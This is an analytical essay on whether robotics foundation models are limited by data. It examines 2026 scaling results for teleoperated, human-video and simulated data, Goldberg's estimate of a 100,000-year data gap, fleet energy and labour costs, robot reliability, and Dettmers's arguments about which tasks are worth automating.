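Several groups have since found similar trends with other kinds of data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates kept rising as teleoperated data from nine types of robot grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, then trained each version further on the same robot demonstrations. The error in predicting hand movements fell by nearly the same amount each time the video data doubled, and robots completed more of their tasks. *Motus2* (2026) found the same pattern with stereo cameras.

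A constant gain for each doubling is close to Dettmers's principle that linear progress needs exponential resources. The gain cannot stay constant forever, because the error cannot fall below zero.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports the best-controlled of the recent experiments. It raised the amount of human video in four steps from nothing to 7,831 hours, while keeping the robot data, simulated data, model, number of training steps and final demonstrations the same. Success on four real tasks, with 20 trials each, improved with each increase in video. Since all versions had the same amount of training, the extra video must have caused the improvement.

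*SWAM* (2026) covers a wider range, but its results are harder to interpret. A robot with no video pretraining failed every attempt, while versions pretrained on up to 90,000 hours of video could do some of the tasks. Those versions were also trained for more steps, so the experiment does not separate the effects of more data and more computation.

At one company, computation seems to have run short before data did. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of work with handheld grippers, but a limited computing budget restricted the scaling experiments to about 20,000 hours. In those experiments, adding data helped more than enlarging the model, and the researchers called the volume of data the main bottleneck. A budget for repeated experiments is a limit on money, though, and the company could still afford to train on the full dataset once.

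### Better methods and more data

In April 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reported a much larger improvement. The dataset had grown to half a million hours. All of the pretraining data still came from devices that people wore or held, and each task needed only about an hour of robot data.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
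| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The average success rate of Generalist AI's robots rose from 64% to 99% in five months, but extra data can explain little of that. The dataset less than doubled, which would cut the average failure rate only from 36% to about 28%, even with Sartor and Thompson's exponent for familiar tasks. The company also changed the pretraining method, let the robots learn from experience and improved how the model runs. It says some other tasks did not reach 99%.

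This weakens the second half of Dettmers's claim. Real-world data may remain expensive, but better methods can reduce how much a robot needs, just as better software reduces the computation a language model needs.

### Whether the curves predict success at new tasks

Most of these studies measure how well a network predicts a movement, not whether the robot completes the task. A robot can follow a demonstration of unlocking a door almost perfectly and still miss the keyhole. The Tsinghua-led study found that prediction error often failed to track real performance, whereas Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation. The results may differ because the two studies varied different things. Zheng and colleagues compared versions of one model trained on different amounts of data, which makes a correlation easier to find.

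In *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters and one with 2 billion had similar prediction errors, but the larger model was better at plugging in a charger. The researchers ran only 25 trials per model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even with 4-bit parameters, the larger model would need about twice as much memory as a Jetson Thor has.

Precision raises the amount of data needed very steeply. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested peg insertion, stacking and ball rolling, and found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate fits

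log N = a + b / (P − c)

where P is the error that the task permits and c is a limit set by the robot system itself. Suppose that tightening the tolerance from 4 millimetres above c to 2 millimetres takes ten times as much data. Tightening it again to 1 millimetre would then take a hundred times as much, and no amount of data would get it below c. Better sensors or motors could lower c, so the cheapest way to improve a robot's precision may be to change the hardware.

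The experiments also provide little evidence about how robots perform tasks for which they have no training. In most of them, researchers pretrain a network, teach it a task and then test it on that task. The results show that pretraining makes teaching easier, but a general-purpose robot should need very little teaching.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, comes closer to that. The company gave the model one recorded demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, without changing its parameters. The model succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After ten small updates to its parameters, using five minutes of data per task, it succeeded in 83%. Generalist AI had been training the model for more than eight months and had not yet seen its improvement level off.

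The result shows that the demonstration time needed to teach a robot a task can fall from hours to seconds. But the tasks were short and simple, and the company changed the model's design during those eight months, so the result is not a scaling law for new tasks.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimated the data gap by comparing the length of robot recordings with the time a person would need to get through the text and images used to train a large model. The 18 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a training run would take about 100,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings and took about a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, robots would need 100,000 years to have as much data as ChatGPT.

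*Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still cited the estimate in Fortune in November 2026. It also reports Goldberg's remark that eight hours of tedious work by a paid demonstrator yield only eight hours of data. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that the industry does not have enough data to train physical AI properly. Dexory sells data that its robots collect, so it benefits if customers believe this.

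Half a million hours is 57 years, which narrows the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. Closing the rest would take about 1,700 years at Generalist AI's rate of 10,000 hours a week, or 11 years if the total doubled every year.

Reading time is also a poor measure of what a robot needs. A four-year-old can handle a spoon, a zip and a door after only 16,000 waking hours. Robot models start with knowledge from internet text and images, so robot data doesn't have to supply it again. Goldberg's figure shows how much smaller robot datasets are than those of language models, but we can't infer from it how large they have to become.

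He was also pessimistic about human video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he thought software could not recover hand movements precisely enough in the foreseeable future. Results since then suggest precision matters less than he expected. Zheng and colleagues' software produced noisy estimates of hand positions, but the model still improved with more video. However, they recorded about 20,000 hours with head-mounted cameras, which show the hands much better than most YouTube videos do. They also got their best results after adding 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data recorded with matching cameras.

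Goldberg's own solution is to put robots to work, which pays for collecting data, and to use that data to improve them. Ambi Robotics built machines that sort packages, using conventional engineering where learned control was not reliable enough. According to a notice for his seminar at MIT, the machines have sorted 100 million packages and collected 200,000 hours of data.

But such data cover a narrow range of tasks. Scientific American points out that Tesla can use its cars to collect driving data, but homes and construction sites vary far more than highways. Dexory's Andrei Danescu argues that useful data come from recording the same operation every day. Such recordings may help a robot run one warehouse, but the Tsinghua-led study found that repeated demonstrations in one place soon stop helping a robot work elsewhere. A fleet has to spread into new places and jobs before its data can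 support a general-purpose robot.

### Whether simulation turns data into computation

A simulator can run many copies of a robot at once, so the amount of simulated data depends on computation instead of human time. Suppose one 700-watt chip can simulate ten robots, including their cameras, at normal speed. Ten thousand such chips would produce 100,000 years of experience in one year and use 61 GWh, slightly more than the 50 GWh used by the chips in the earlier example of a training run. Simulation could therefore provide enough data to close Goldberg's gap in quantity, using an amount of energy that AI companies already use.

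Making simulated data accurate is harder than producing more of it. Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects. Goldberg calls simulation notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.

Several teams nevertheless transferred manual skills from simulation to real robots in 2026. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), robots moved objects in four real environments, with 120 trials for each model. Two models trained on simulated data clearly beat a leading model trained on real demonstrations. A third also did much better than an older model of the same design trained on real data, so the simulated data must account for that improvement.

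In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 simulated demonstrations did about as well as one trained on 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 69% of trials in rearranged settings, compared with 23% for the robot trained on 100 real demonstrations. The larger dataset gives simulation an advantage in the second comparison, but the reason to simulate is that it makes more data easier to produce.

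Other results show that transfer from simulation to real robots can be fragile. *FetchMan* (2026) reports that a humanoid trained entirely in simulation walked to objects and picked them up in 73.3% of real attempts. When the researchers replaced the part of the network that interprets images, success at the full task fell to zero, although the replacement had worked moderately well in simulation. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports only 35% success on four tasks with a real arm, after about 800 simulated demonstrations for each.

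Simulation therefore turns part of the data problem into a computing problem. Engineers still have to build varied scenes, model materials such as wet cloth, and test the result on real hardware. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, they need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At a minute per attempt, that takes 50 hours per task, and adding chips doesn't shorten it.

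### The energy used by a fleet

Even a large fleet of robots uses little energy to collect real data. If 10,000 robots each draw 500 watts and run half the time, they collect about 44 million hours of data a year and use about 22 GWh. That is less than half of what the chips use in one large training run. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2.2 million.

If each robot needs an operator, the fleet needs some 22,000 full-time operators. At $20 an hour, their wages come to about $880 million a year, 400 times the electricity bill. Buying the robots would cost $200 million at $20,000 each, and their joints and hands wear out. Robots that work unsupervised would save the wages, but they must already be fairly competent.

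Training on the data also takes little energy at present. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter network processes 800 tokens ten times for each second of recording. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training on an hour of data takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about 0.6 kilowatt-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, close to the 0.5 kilowatt-hours the robot used to record that hour. One pass through half a million hours would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of a frontier training run.

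Generalist AI's own figures also suggest that collection is the slower step. In November 2025 the company said its system could train on 6.85 years (60,000 hours) of recordings a day. At that speed it could go through the whole dataset in four and a half days, while collecting the same amount at 10,000 hours a week would take 27 weeks. The company had found a way to keep collecting data, but it overstated this when it declared in the same announcement that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

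Power would matter more if the data gap closed. Training the same small network on one pass through 100,000 years of recordings would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as a frontier run. A network ten times larger would need 10²⁸. Companies are building data centres to handle runs of this size, so shortages of robots, operators and time limit what robots learn long before electricity does.

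The cost of closing the gap is also less prohibitive than Dettmers suggests. Paying people $20 an hour to record 100,000 years of work with wearable cameras and handheld grippers would cost $17.5 billion in wages. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot start-ups in the first eleven months of 2026, and the 10 GW data centre project in Epoch AI's example would cost $90 billion. Robot data on this scale is no longer obviously "too expensive", though few companies could fund it and none would without good evidence that it would work.

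### What working robots can do

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* examined how reliably robots can do particular jobs in 2026. Robots regularly do only one of its 11 object-handling tasks commercially: picking varied items in warehouses, where they succeed more than 99% of the time. In laboratories, they can also sort packages, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom reasonably well. The remaining seven tasks, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, are further away.

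Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is getting robots to apply what they learn to new objects and places. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed inspection, but towels are nearly all alike. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans.

Factories and warehouses are more controlled settings. Epoch AI reports that the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to insert connectors into battery packs, and that CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

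Whether a 95% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. A robot that handles 60 items an hour would fail about three times an hour. If a person can fix each failure in a minute, one person could look after about 20 robots. Ambi's machines already work this way. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a human operator helps out. But a job with 20 steps in a row, each with a 95% chance of success, would succeed only 36% of the time.

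Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot technology needs at least ten years after its laboratory demonstrations to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine. The jump from GEN-0 to GEN-1 looks much faster, but Generalist AI measured it on selected tasks under its own conditions. Brooks's rule is about products that customers buy, so GEN-1 has not yet disproved it.

In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Steve Newman (2026) warns against judging progress from demonstration videos, which may show the only success in a hundred attempts. More data could fix some of the difficulties Newman lists, but not others. With enough examples, a network could learn to see where to grasp an object in a cluttered cupboard, handle floppy materials and change a plan when a bolt sticks.

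Robot hands are limited partly by their hardware. A human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has some 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot fingertips contain thousands of sensors, but none of these can withstand heavy use. Newman also lists endurance and power for electronics as problems, and notes that wheels ease both. A robot also needs to know where a household keeps its supplies, or whether a nursing home resident always walks with a limp. No general dataset contains such facts, so the robot would have to ask or learn them on site.

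### Which tasks are worth automating

Dettmers also argues that most of the physical tasks robots still cannot do are not worth automating. This argument has some support in manufacturing. Epoch AI describes the view that factories have already divided their work between specialised machines and people who do the thinking, so better robot hands would make a large difference in few jobs. Better hands might still help smaller firms that cannot afford a custom production line.

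His dishwasher example is less convincing. Nobody would buy a robot just to save two minutes a day, but a $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs $11 a day, and that could be worth it to a household if the robot also did the laundry, cleaned the kitchen and tidied up. Epoch AI reports that laundry folding and cleaning are the features people request most. It thinks a robot that did both with more than 90% reliability would open a large market at around $20,000.

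A general-purpose robot is valuable because it can do many small jobs, none of which would justify its own machine. Dettmers judges each job separately, which makes sense for specialised robots but not for the general ones his definition of AGI requires.
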